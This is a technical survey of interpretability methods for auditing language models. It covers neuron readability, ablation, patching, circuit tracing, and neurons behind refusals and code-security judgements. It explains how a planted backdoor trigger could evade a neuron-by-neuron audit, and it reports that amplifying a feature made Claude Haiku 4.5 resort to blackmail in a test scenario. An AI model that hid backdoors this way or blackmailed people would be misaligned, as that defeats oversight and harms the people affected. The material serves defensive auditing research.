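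Many of the stable features were copies of neurons. In the smallest transcoders, with about 32,000 features, 78% of the stable features matched a single neuron. In the largest, about 48% did, so much of the stable structure there did not come from individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how the transcoder and the original layer respond to small changes in their input, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A full transcoder scored about 0.3, as did its neuron-like features alone. All its other features together scored only about 0.05.

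Finally, they kept only the layer's strongest neurons and set the others to zero, which badly damaged the model's predictions. After they trained a simple linear correction for the layer's output, the predictions were closer to the original model's than they were with a transcoder, although the transcoder still reproduced the layer's output more accurately. Much of what the transcoder reconstructs therefore seems to have little effect on the model's predictions. An auditor could still need some of it, because these tests also used ordinary text.

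### The case for returning to neurons

Cammarata now thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for GoogLeNet, and attributes the messy last layers to architectural problems and to weak tools that made the neurons look messier than they were. Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also readable. The smaller ones had neurons for broader categories, not the combinations of unrelated things that superposition would predict. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for cars in general where a larger one had several for particular kinds.

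The car circuit also has a simpler interpretation. Superposition requires later neurons to recover the car from the combination of dog neurons, and Cammarata found none that do. Cammarata also never saw another circuit of this kind. If the simpler interpretation is right, the field generalised from one misread example, though the low scores for language models were separate evidence.

For most of the remaining cases, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron starts with one pattern and extends to neighbouring ones during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call it polysemantic, although each step makes sense.

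Cammarata's estimates for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B and are given as percentages of poles, where a pole is either the positive or the negative end of a neuron's range. Roughly 90% of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

Tigges and colleagues tested how many neurons a model needs at any one time. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each MLP layer consists of many small groups of neurons and a router selects a few groups for each token. For each token, they set the most weakly activated 92.2% of neurons in the selected groups to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%.

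For each occasion on which a neuron is strongly active, Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive it and how its output affects later ones. They grouped occasions with similar circuits into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for the great majority of their effect. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes.

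Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, the neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to relate neurons in different parts of a model.

Shone and Dunlap's third finding was that they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A mechanism can therefore involve many neurons and still be interpretable, as long as each neuron's role makes sense on its own. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features.

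### What counts as one concept

The results from 2026 use different definitions, and a neuron can pass one and fail another.

| Work | What it examines | What counts as one concept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Text that activates one end of a neuron's range | One main job, including related offshoots | About 90% of poles |
| Tigges and colleagues | The circuit around the neuron when it is strongly active | One computational function | Most neurons have one mode, or one dominant mode |
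| Shone and Dunlap | What the neuron adds to the output | Related meanings within one contribution | Two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer |

The "John" neuron, for example, has two unrelated topics if judged by its input but only one if judged by its output. It would have one mode if the same circuit drove it for both topics, and two if different circuits did. Each description is correct, but an auditor looking for neurons involved in password cracking needs the one based on input.

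Shone and Dunlap's figure would be low for any neuron that adds a single clear concept in many unrelated situations. A neuron always writes along the same vector, so it could add different concepts only if that vector mixed them or if its positive and negative activations had different meanings. The figure is good evidence that such mixtures are rare, but not that 99% of neurons are activated by a single cause.

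Counting poles also makes neurons look tidier, because a neuron with one topic at each end counts as two clean poles, though it would have counted as polysemantic in earlier studies. This is reasonable for gated neurons, since their two ends have opposite effects on the output. What counts as an offshoot is harder to define. Someone who knew only that a neuron detects "iy" would not predict that it also detects "do it yourself", yet Cammarata would count this as one job.

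Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the 90% as a rough indication. The figure depends on how far down the activation range the auditor looks. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, and one for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. When Cammarata examined smaller samples more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. inneratom-ai, a group that has disputed the sparsity results, plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

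Other studies find less consistency among the inputs that activate a neuron weakly. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), on image models, reports that inputs causing lower activations are often very different from those causing the highest, and hard to predict from them. It suggests describing a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easily a judge could tell one unit's examples from another's. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the top of the activation range, but noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range.

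Some of that polysemanticity appears to be real. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 and no neuron devoted to the colour. The transcoder had features that combined two to four neurons and responded only to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the model itself uses such combinations as units.

### Why readable neurons may not explain a model

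The number of neurons a model needs for each token is a practical obstacle to analysing them individually. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of ordinary dense models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

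Even for the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, the share of active neurons that their rule keeps depends on which neurons are counted. Each layer also has a shared group of neurons that is always active, which they left untouched. inneratom-ai calculates that including this group raises the share from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together would lower it to 12%. The model is still sparse by this measure, but explaining one token could involve far more neurons than a person can read.

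Even if we had correct descriptions of all those neurons, we would still need to explain their connections. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) study how two components can have a large weight between them without ever being active together on real text. They call such weights interference if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. These weights arise because components communicate through a residual stream with too few dimensions to keep their outputs separate. For example, all the neurons of Qwen3-8B share a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors must overlap.

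An auditor could easily mistake interference for a backdoor, or the reverse. In both cases the weights contain a strong connection between two components that ordinary text never activates together. The auditor would need an input that activates both to learn whether the connection does anything, and may not have one.

Neurons could be readable even if the residual stream is compressed. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the residual stream, where it is most needed, but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Turner and colleagues still described the neurons as polysemantic in August 2026, so the question remains open even among researchers at Anthropic.

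Learned directions are not a safe alternative to single neurons. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one direction that makes a language model do four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Two other directions each produced their own task, but their sum produced an unrelated one. Hewitt constructed these directions deliberately, so the result does not show how often a model's own features behave this way. Still, an auditor who knows what a direction or a neuron's output vector does at low strength cannot assume that it does more of the same at high strength.

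In reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters asked for results on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and malicious prompts. These are the important cases for an auditor, because a 2.9% rise in loss is an average over ordinary text. If that text does not contain a backdoor's trigger, deleting the backdoor would not raise the loss.

### What a neuron-by-neuron audit could find

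Reading neurons works best when a hidden mechanism runs through a few strongly active neurons with clear outputs. It can also work on a larger mechanism if enough of its parts are recognisably related, as with the neurons behind a single fact. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search does, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

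A trigger phrase is harder to find with single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases from web text, looked for the neuron and the transcoder feature that best detected each one, and checked whether the example that activated each most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the phrases with transcoder features and for almost none with neurons. The neurons could still distinguish text with the phrase from text without it very well, but their strongest examples were about something else. In a newer mixture-of-experts model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, neurons passed this check for 20.1% of the phrases.

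A planted phrase such as Khilar's "Quartz ledger:" could be hidden in the same way. The neurons that respond to it might have accurate descriptions that never mention it, as with the Colorado neuron and its rare second mode. A transcoder might not help, because it is unlikely to learn a feature for a phrase missing from its training text.

Reading neurons would be least useful against a mechanism made of many weak contributions. Suppose a trigger raises the activations of 400 neurons by 0.1 each, and each neuron's output vector has a component of 0.1 along the direction that produces the payload. Together they add

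400 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 4

along that direction. A single neuron whose output vector has length 1 and points along the same direction would need an activation of 4 to do as much, and it would stand out in any list of extremes. None of the 400 would. Models seem to make little use of such weak activations on ordinary text, since Tigges and colleagues could remove most of them cheaply, but that is no guarantee about a behaviour someone planted.

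An auditor who has an input that produces the behaviour can check this by setting all the weak activations to zero and running the input again. If the behaviour persists, the strong neurons are enough to produce it and are worth reading. If it disappears, the auditor needs to study groups of neurons or learned directions. Either way, attention heads need separate study because they contain no neurons and, in the refusal mechanism that Chu and colleagues traced, they are the first components to respond to a harmful word.

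## Tracing a circuit and testing it by intervention

The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly show when it is active, but the model may not use it for the behaviour the auditor cares about. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, give an example with two learned features that respond to the word "green". The two had similar top examples, promoted similar tokens, and were active on the same token of a question about the colour of grass. Inhibiting the first changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the second had no effect. But when the prompt asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

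The two features connected to different later features. Goel and colleagues tested how informative such connections are by having Claude Opus 4.7 guess which of three to five similar-looking features would change a model's answer. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.457 from the top examples alone and 0.355 when it also saw which tokens each feature promotes and which later features it connects to. These connections also matter for audits. Of several features related to desperation, only one connected to features about acting on it, and strengthening that one made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario where it normally refuses.

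### Ablation, patching and attribution

Researchers measure a component's effect on a score, which is often the logit of one answer minus the logit of another. Besides ablation, they use activation patching, which runs the model on two prompts and copies the component's activation from one run into the other. If the prompts differ only in whether the subject is "parent" or "parents", the change in the score shows how much of the difference between singular and plural the component carries.

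Gradient attribution estimates the same change without making it:

effect ≈ (a − a′) × ∂S/∂a

Here a is the activation, a′ is the baseline (zero, or the value on the other prompt) and S is the score. One backward pass gives the gradient for every neuron.

| Method | What the researcher supplies | What it gives | Cost for N components on one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | A prompt, a score and a replacement value | The measured effect of fixing each component | About N forward passes |
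| Activation patching | Two prompts and a score | The measured effect of swapping each component's value | About N forward passes |
| Gradient attribution | A prompt, a score and a baseline | An estimated effect for every component | One or two forward passes and one backward pass |

Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, and ablating each one separately would take that many forward passes per prompt. Researchers therefore use attribution to shortlist neurons, then test those by ablation or patching.

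The replacement value affects the result. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results from setting components to zero, perhaps because later components rely on their average output. They used averages over similar prompts instead, which remove the information that varies between prompts and keep the rest. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such choices on one scale. For a neuron with activation a₁ on a true statement and a₂ on a matching false one, replacing a₁ with v gives the dose

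λ = 2(v − m) / (a₁ − a₂)

where m is the midpoint of a₁ and a₂. The normal model has λ = 1, and a full swap has λ = −1. If a₁ is 3 and a₂ is 1, setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −2, which goes well beyond a swap. Setting it to a dataset average of 2.5 gives λ = 0.5 and removes only a quarter of the difference. Two researchers could ablate the same neuron and reach different conclusions for this reason alone.

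### When attribution and ablation disagree

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 and the score's gradient with respect to it is 0.5. With a baseline of zero, attribution predicts that ablation will lower the score by

2.0 × 0.5 = 1.0

But when the researcher ablates the neuron, the score falls by only 0.3. The gradient is the slope at the current activation, and ablation moves the activation far from that value.

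Saturation is one possible cause. Suppose the neuron affects the score only through a later ReLU neuron, which contributes

0.5 × ReLU(a − 1.4)

At a = 2.0 this contribution is 0.3 and its slope is 0.5. Once a falls below 1.4, the later neuron outputs zero, so further decreases in a have no effect. Saturation can also cause the opposite error. If the contribution were 0.5 × min(a, 1), the slope at 2.0 would be zero and attribution would predict no effect, although ablation would lower the score by 0.5. An auditor who relied on gradients would leave this neuron off the shortlist.

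Later layers can also compensate for an ablated neuron. Suppose the neuron contributes 0.5a to the score, and a backup component contributes ReLU(0.7 − 0.7a). When a = 2.0, the backup outputs zero, so it doesn't affect the gradient. Ablating the neuron by setting a to 0 removes 1.0 from the score, but the backup then adds 0.7, so the score falls by only 0.3.

Alternatively, a later component may always partly offset the neuron by contributing −0.35a. Ablating the neuron then removes both its own contribution of 1.0 and the offsetting −0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. A gradient through the whole model includes the later component, so it correctly predicts 0.3. Attribution gives 1.0 here only if it counts just the neuron's direct contribution.

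Halving the activation distinguishes these explanations:

| Explanation | Fall in score at a = 1.0 | Fall in score at a = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Backup that switches on | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Constant opposition | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Integrated gradients is a form of attribution that takes more compute because it averages the gradient over several activations between the baseline and the current value. In the saturation example, the slope is 0.5 at three of the ten steps from 0.2 to 2.0 and zero at the other seven. The average slope is therefore 0.15, and multiplying it by 2.0 gives the correct effect of 0.3.

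Compensation is common in real models. When Wang and colleagues ablated the attention heads that normally do a task in GPT-2 small, other heads that had not been doing it took over. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues saw one attention layer compensate for the loss of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured compensation for the loss of individual heads on general text and found it imperfect and noisy.

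Ahmad and colleagues argue that most of it is constant opposition. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed these core neurons in steps and measured the contribution E of later components, which they modelled as a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

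The slope γ was clearly different from zero for 68 of 81 later components. It was negative for 52 of those 68, meaning that these components oppose the core neurons even in the normal model. The fitted lines also predicted the responses at doses that Ahmad and colleagues had left out of the fit, but the lines hold only up to a full swap, beyond which the response flattens. Ahmad and colleagues had selected the later components for promoting or suppressing words for truth and falsity, so opposition may be less common among other components.

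A backdoor that survives the ablation of one neuron may still depend on that neuron. An auditor can check by also ablating suspected backup components, or by holding later components at their normal values during the ablation.

### From one component to a circuit

The same methods can locate the rest of a circuit. Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They worked back from the output using path patching, which replaces what one component passes to a chosen later component without changing its other connections. The replacement values came from prompts with three unrelated names.

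Wang and colleagues first used path patching to find three heads that copy the name they attend to. They then patched the paths into these heads and found four others that turn the first three heads' attention away from John, the repeated name. Those four depend on heads that detect the repetition. The full circuit has 26 attention heads. An auditor can trace what drives a suspicious neuron in the same way, using the neuron's activation as the score.

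### Neuron circuits in Llama

Arora and colleagues traced circuits made of single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features had used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, each of which is a weighted sum of all the layer's neurons. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest the circuits are smaller because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes the model's computations more likely to align with individual neurons.

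Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". For each of four sentence types, they ranked neurons by attribution on 300 pairs of prompts, left the highest-ranked neurons unchanged and fixed the others at their average activations. They then scored the circuit on 40 new pairs.

With integrated gradients, which took ten backward passes, neurons were somewhat less sparse than sparse-autoencoder features. RelP, which takes one backward pass, closed the gap. It treats the model as nearly linear around a given prompt by holding its attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed. In a gated neuron, it also writes SiLU(z) as z × σ(z) and fixes σ(z), the sigmoid of z.

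A gated neuron is still a product of two changing numbers, so multiplying each input by its gradient and adding the results counts the neuron's activation twice. The earlier example, with inputs 3 and 2, has an activation of about 5.7, but this calculation gives about 11.4. RelP halves the gradient to correct this. These changes affect only the attribution, and Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

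About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly. These totals count a neuron once for each token position where it matters. Results were similar for two Gemma 2 models. RelP has less of an advantage with larger components. On a benchmark that uses whole attention heads and MLP layers, its average error was 0.08, the same as a simpler gradient method's.

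Although these circuits contain few neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to recover more than 80% of the effect. The sentences also follow fixed templates, and the score compares only two verbs, so the result does not show that 100 neurons could explain an open-ended behaviour.

Arora and colleagues also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Attribution selected 257 neurons for this prompt, from which they hand-picked 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer in ways that fitted the group's label. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

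In the "say a capital" group, changing only neuron 8079 in layer 23 switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 test questions. This is good evidence that single neurons can have a clear causal role. The six groups are weaker evidence for the whole explanation, because they leave out 234 of the selected neurons and each test used a factor chosen for that group.

Another experiment shows how much a description based on activating text can miss. Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 addition problems and looked for neurons whose attribution depended on the last digit of the sum. The automated description of neuron 10677 in layer 21 mentions the word "and" before lists, but the neuron's attribution separated sums ending in 1 from all others almost perfectly, with a score of 0.999 where 0.5 is chance. They found neurons like this for all ten digits. As a check, they looked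 for neurons that track remainders after division by 3 or 7, which should not help with decimal addition, and found none.

### Attribution graphs

The question about Dallas comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which uses learned features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and help reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. An attribution graph then connects the features active on one prompt. The strength of a connection is the first feature's activation times its weight on the second, the same calculation as 2.0 × 0.5 above.

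The graph for Dallas contained a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", and a more direct one. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected "say a capital". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". Arora and colleagues also found similar steps in a different model, without training a transcoder.

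No single figure says what share of behaviour such graphs explain:

- Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.
- In a small research model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers with transcoder features, and the most likely next token stayed the same in about half of cases.
- In one example graph from that model, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens. The rest came from error nodes, which stand for whatever the features failed to reproduce.
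- Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation.

The gaps can be large on the prompts an auditor cares about. Ameisen and colleagues traced a disguised request for malware that the model refused. Error nodes made up almost all of the graph at the disguised words, so the researchers could not see what had led to the refusal. The graphs also take attention patterns as given. For a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that the model copied the letter "B" but not how it recognised B as the right answer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns.

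Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their activation, because setting them to zero changed the output too little. This shows that a feature can change the output, but not that it normally has such a large effect.

They also found that transcoder features did better than neurons on all their measures, after setting weakly active neurons to zero. Arora and colleagues reply that the comparison is unfair because nobody had applied the same gradient-based tracing to neurons. Using neurons also avoids the computation needed to train a transcoder, which Ameisen and colleagues estimate would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 graphics processor for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2.

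### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a good circuit. It should perform the task as well as the whole model (faithfulness), include everything the model uses for the task (completeness) and include nothing irrelevant (minimality). Arora and colleagues measure the first two as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

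where m is the average score, M the whole model, C the circuit alone, M∖C the model without the circuit, and ∅ the model with everything ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, because nothing should be left when it is gone.

A circuit can pass one test and fail another. In these examples, A, B and D are components, and the score is 1 if the behaviour appears and 0 otherwise.

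| What produces the behaviour | Proposed circuit | Faithfulness | Completeness | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either A or B | A | 1 | 1 | Misses a second route |
| A and B together | A | 0 | 0 | Cannot produce the behaviour alone |
| A | A and D | 1 | 0 | D is irrelevant |
| Either A or B | A and B | 1 | 0 | None |

The circuit in the top row would mislead an auditor most. It reproduces a backdoor perfectly, but deleting it leaves the backdoor working through B. The circuit in the bottom row is correct, although removing A or B alone changes nothing. For this reason, Wang and colleagues' stricter version of completeness compares the circuit with the whole model after removing the same subset of components from both, for every possible subset. Their own circuit failed their hardest tests. Because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and one of 200 neurons has about 10⁶⁰,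 most researchers remove only the whole circuit, as *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) recommends.

Faithfulness scores can be misleading too. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores of 3.48 for a circuit in one model and 0.07 for a circuit in another. Neither circuit matches its model well, and the one with the higher score favors the right answer by a far larger margin than the model does. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) recommends measuring task accuracy instead of differences in logits, and finds that circuits discovered by patching often have low accuracy. For example, a circuit might still give "Mary" a higher logit than "John" when its most likely next word is neither.

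In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) applied the criteria to more recent models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They studied how a model learns from examples in its prompt to label sentences with made-up words. In Qwen3-4B, 79 attention heads preserved about 60% of the model's preference for the right label. They replaced the other heads' outputs only at the last token, so the experiment tests how the model reads out its answer, not how it stores the examples.

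The result depended heavily on the replacement values. With averages from ordinary text, an earlier 67-head version of the circuit preserved none of the preference, and neither did a random set of the same size. With values from matching prompts, the 79 heads did clearly better than random heads. A larger circuit of 189 heads produced a stronger preference for the right label than the whole model did, because the heads it left out mostly reduced that preference.

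No single head was necessary. Ablating one head lowered the log-odds of the correct label by at most 0.14. Ablating 20 heads with the same role lowered them by 0.74, while ablating 20 random heads had almost no effect. An auditor who tested the same-role heads one at a time might dismiss all of them.

### Evidence that a circuit is responsible

A researcher should test a circuit on inputs not used to find it before calling it responsible for a behaviour. The circuit should produce the behaviour on its own, and removing it from the model should stop the behaviour. Removal should also leave unrelated abilities intact, since general damage to the model would stop most behaviours. It is also useful to compare the circuit with random sets of connections of the same size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 such sets, and every circuit does better than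 all of its random sets.

Swaps are better evidence than deletions because a damaged model might fail to say "Austin" for many reasons, but it is unlikely to say "Sacramento" by accident. The equivalent test for a backdoor is to activate the suspected circuit on a prompt without the trigger and see whether the payload appears.

Claims about connections between components need separate tests. Gao and Gao replaced the outputs of 20 attention heads with their outputs on a prompt that called for the other label, which changed the log-odds by 1.08. Holding the inputs of later attention heads at their normal values reduced the change to 0.81, and also holding the inputs of later MLP layers reduced it to 0.39. The 20 heads therefore act partly through later layers, but more than a third of their effect reaches the output directly.

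Even a circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that produces the behaviour. If removing it disables a backdoor for one trigger phrase, a different phrase could still activate the same payload through another circuit. To detect this, the auditor would need to test an input containing that other phrase.

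## Neurons that refusals and security judgements depend on

Finding the neurons behind a behaviour is much easier when the behaviour is already known. A researcher studying how a model refuses harmful requests, for example, can prompt as many refusals as needed and compare the model's activations with those on requests it answers. Most research on security-critical neurons studies known behaviours, such as judging whether code is vulnerable or malicious, or the refusals that protect chat models from misuse.

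### Comparing two sets of prompts

The researcher collects one set of prompts that involve the behaviour and a second set that do not, and looks for neurons that respond differently to the two. The simplest score for neuron n is

S_n = (average of a_n on the first set) − (average of a_n on the second set)

Suppose one neuron has an average activation of 3.0 on harmful requests and 2.9 on harmless ones, and another has averages of 0.6 and 0.1. The score is the difference between the two averages, so the first neuron scores 0.1 and the second scores 0.5. The first neuron is far more active, but it probably responds to requests of any kind.

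The sets of harmful and harmless requests should match in every other respect. If the harmful requests are also longer, neurons that respond to length will score well too. *ContractLens* (2026), which looks for neurons that recognise malicious smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), tries to avoid this problem by favouring neurons that respond more to changes in the malicious logic than to superficial changes in the code.

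A neuron can respond differently to the two sets without affecting the output, so many researchers also use attribution. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) looks for neurons that matter for one programming language and scores each by the average of

|a_n| × |∂L/∂a_n|

where L is the model's loss. The score is high only if the neuron is active and a small change in its activation would change the loss. The study then ablates the highest-scoring neurons and compares the damage with that from ablating equally many random ones. The last step is to check for side effects.

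This procedure needs examples of the behaviour, though not a description of what a neuron does. An auditor looking for an unknown backdoor does not have those examples. The auditor could work through a list of suspected behaviours, but each comparison can only find neurons for a difference the auditor thought to put into the prompts.

### Recognising vulnerable code

Al Atiiq and colleagues had Gemma-2-2b judge C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a collection with fairly reliable labels. The vulnerable half of the functions had nine kinds of flaw, including writing past the end of a buffer and using memory after freeing it. They selected the 20 neurons in layer 7 with the highest S_n, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer.

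For the ablations, they used only functions that the model had classified correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. They replaced whole layers with their average activations and set single neurons and heads to zero.

| What they ablated | Vulnerable code still detected | Safe code still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
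| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| One attention head in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

Removing 20 neurons eliminated half of the detections. This is a large effect, but it is hard to know how much of it is specific to those neurons, because the results include no comparison with 20 random neurons from the same layer. Accuracy also started at 100%, so any disturbance could only lower it, including on functions that the model barely got right.

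The percentages in the table imply that only about 27% of the functions used for ablation were vulnerable. If Al Atiiq and colleagues used every function the model had classified correctly, the model had detected at most 37% of the vulnerable functions and was already biased towards answering "safe". Ablation that strengthened this bias would lower detection and leave the verdicts on safe code mostly unchanged, as ablating the 20 neurons did.

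Al Atiiq and colleagues also conclude that the model relies mainly on recognising safe patterns, such as a check that an index lies within an array, and classifies code as vulnerable when it finds none. They base this on the five attention heads that differed most between the two classes, all of which concentrated their attention more sharply on safe code. If so, irrelevant safety checks could make the model classify vulnerable code as safe.

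The ablations do not fit this account well. Disabling a head that recognises safe patterns should make the model call more code vulnerable. Disabling the head in the table, which is one of the five, instead made the model miss 38.5% of the vulnerable functions it had detected before. Attention is sharper on safe code, but the model may not use it in the way Al Atiiq and colleagues suggest.

Al Atiiq and colleagues used a patching experiment to locate the decision later in the network. They added the average activation for safe code to the model's activations on vulnerable functions. Doing this at layer 14 changed the verdict to "safe" in more than 45% of cases, but doing it at any layer up to 9 changed the verdict in fewer than 20%. The 20 neurons in layer 7 may therefore supply evidence that later layers turn into a verdict.

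Vulnerable functions also had many more active units per layer, averaging 25,000 to 220,000 compared with 5,000 to 15,000 for safe functions. A layer of Gemma-2-2b has only 9,216 neurons, so these counts probably add up activity over all the tokens in a function. If so, part of the difference could be due to the vulnerable functions being longer.

### Recognising malware

*Which Neurons Detect Malicious Code?* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) looks for neurons that affect how three general-purpose models judge whole software packages. The models are Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The study used 1,500 malicious and 1,500 benign packages from PyPI, the main public repository for Python code.

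Dao and colleagues divided the neurons into those that help malware detection and those that inhibit it. Amplifying the first group while suppressing the second could raise accuracy. Doing the reverse made the models give nearly the same verdict for every package. The size and consistency of these effects varied greatly between the three models, so an auditor can't assume that a result from one model will hold for another.

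These results show that the neurons affect the verdict, but a change in accuracy can have a simpler cause than better recognition of malware. Suppose a model flags 60% of malicious packages and 10% of benign ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is

(60% + 90%) / 2 = 75%

If an intervention makes the model more likely to flag any package, so that it flags 85% of malicious packages and 20% of benign ones, accuracy rises to 82.5%. The reverse intervention could make the model call everything benign, which gives 50%. Neurons that only change how readily the model flags packages could therefore produce both results. It would be evidence of actual recognition if the intervention improved how well the model ranks malicious packages above benign ones, regardless of threshold, and did so more than the same change to random neurons.

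### How well ranking methods find what refusal depends on

In several chat models, refusal can depend on a small share of the neurons. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the usual ranking methods reliably find the parts that refusal depends on. Its unit of analysis is a row of a weight matrix, which produces one number in a layer's output. A gated neuron has two such rows, w_gate and w_up, and attention layers have rows too.

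They first tested how well each method ranks rows by general importance. In five base models, they zeroed the 30% of rows each method ranked lowest and measured perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between. If a ranking is good, this should raise perplexity only a little. In Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity was 98 with integrated gradients and 830 with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which RelP builds on. Combining the two rankings lowered it to 66. Ranking rows by average activation gave about 140,000, worse than guessing at random from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

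The ranking by average activation was nevertheless very stable, with a rank correlation of 0.994 between the orders computed from 8 and 128 samples of text. Among the attribution methods, LRP gave the least stable ranking, at 0.913. Stability was a poor guide here to whether a ranking was right, although researchers sometimes use it as one.

Eswar and colleagues then tried to make chat models refuse harmful requests more often. Using 64 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, they identified rows that worked against refusal specifically on the harmful prompts and set those rows to zero. As a control, they zeroed the same number of random rows in each layer. The table gives the refusal rate on 500 new harmful prompts per category for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with rows chosen by LRP.

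| Category | Rows set to zero | Refusal, chosen rows | Refusal, random rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

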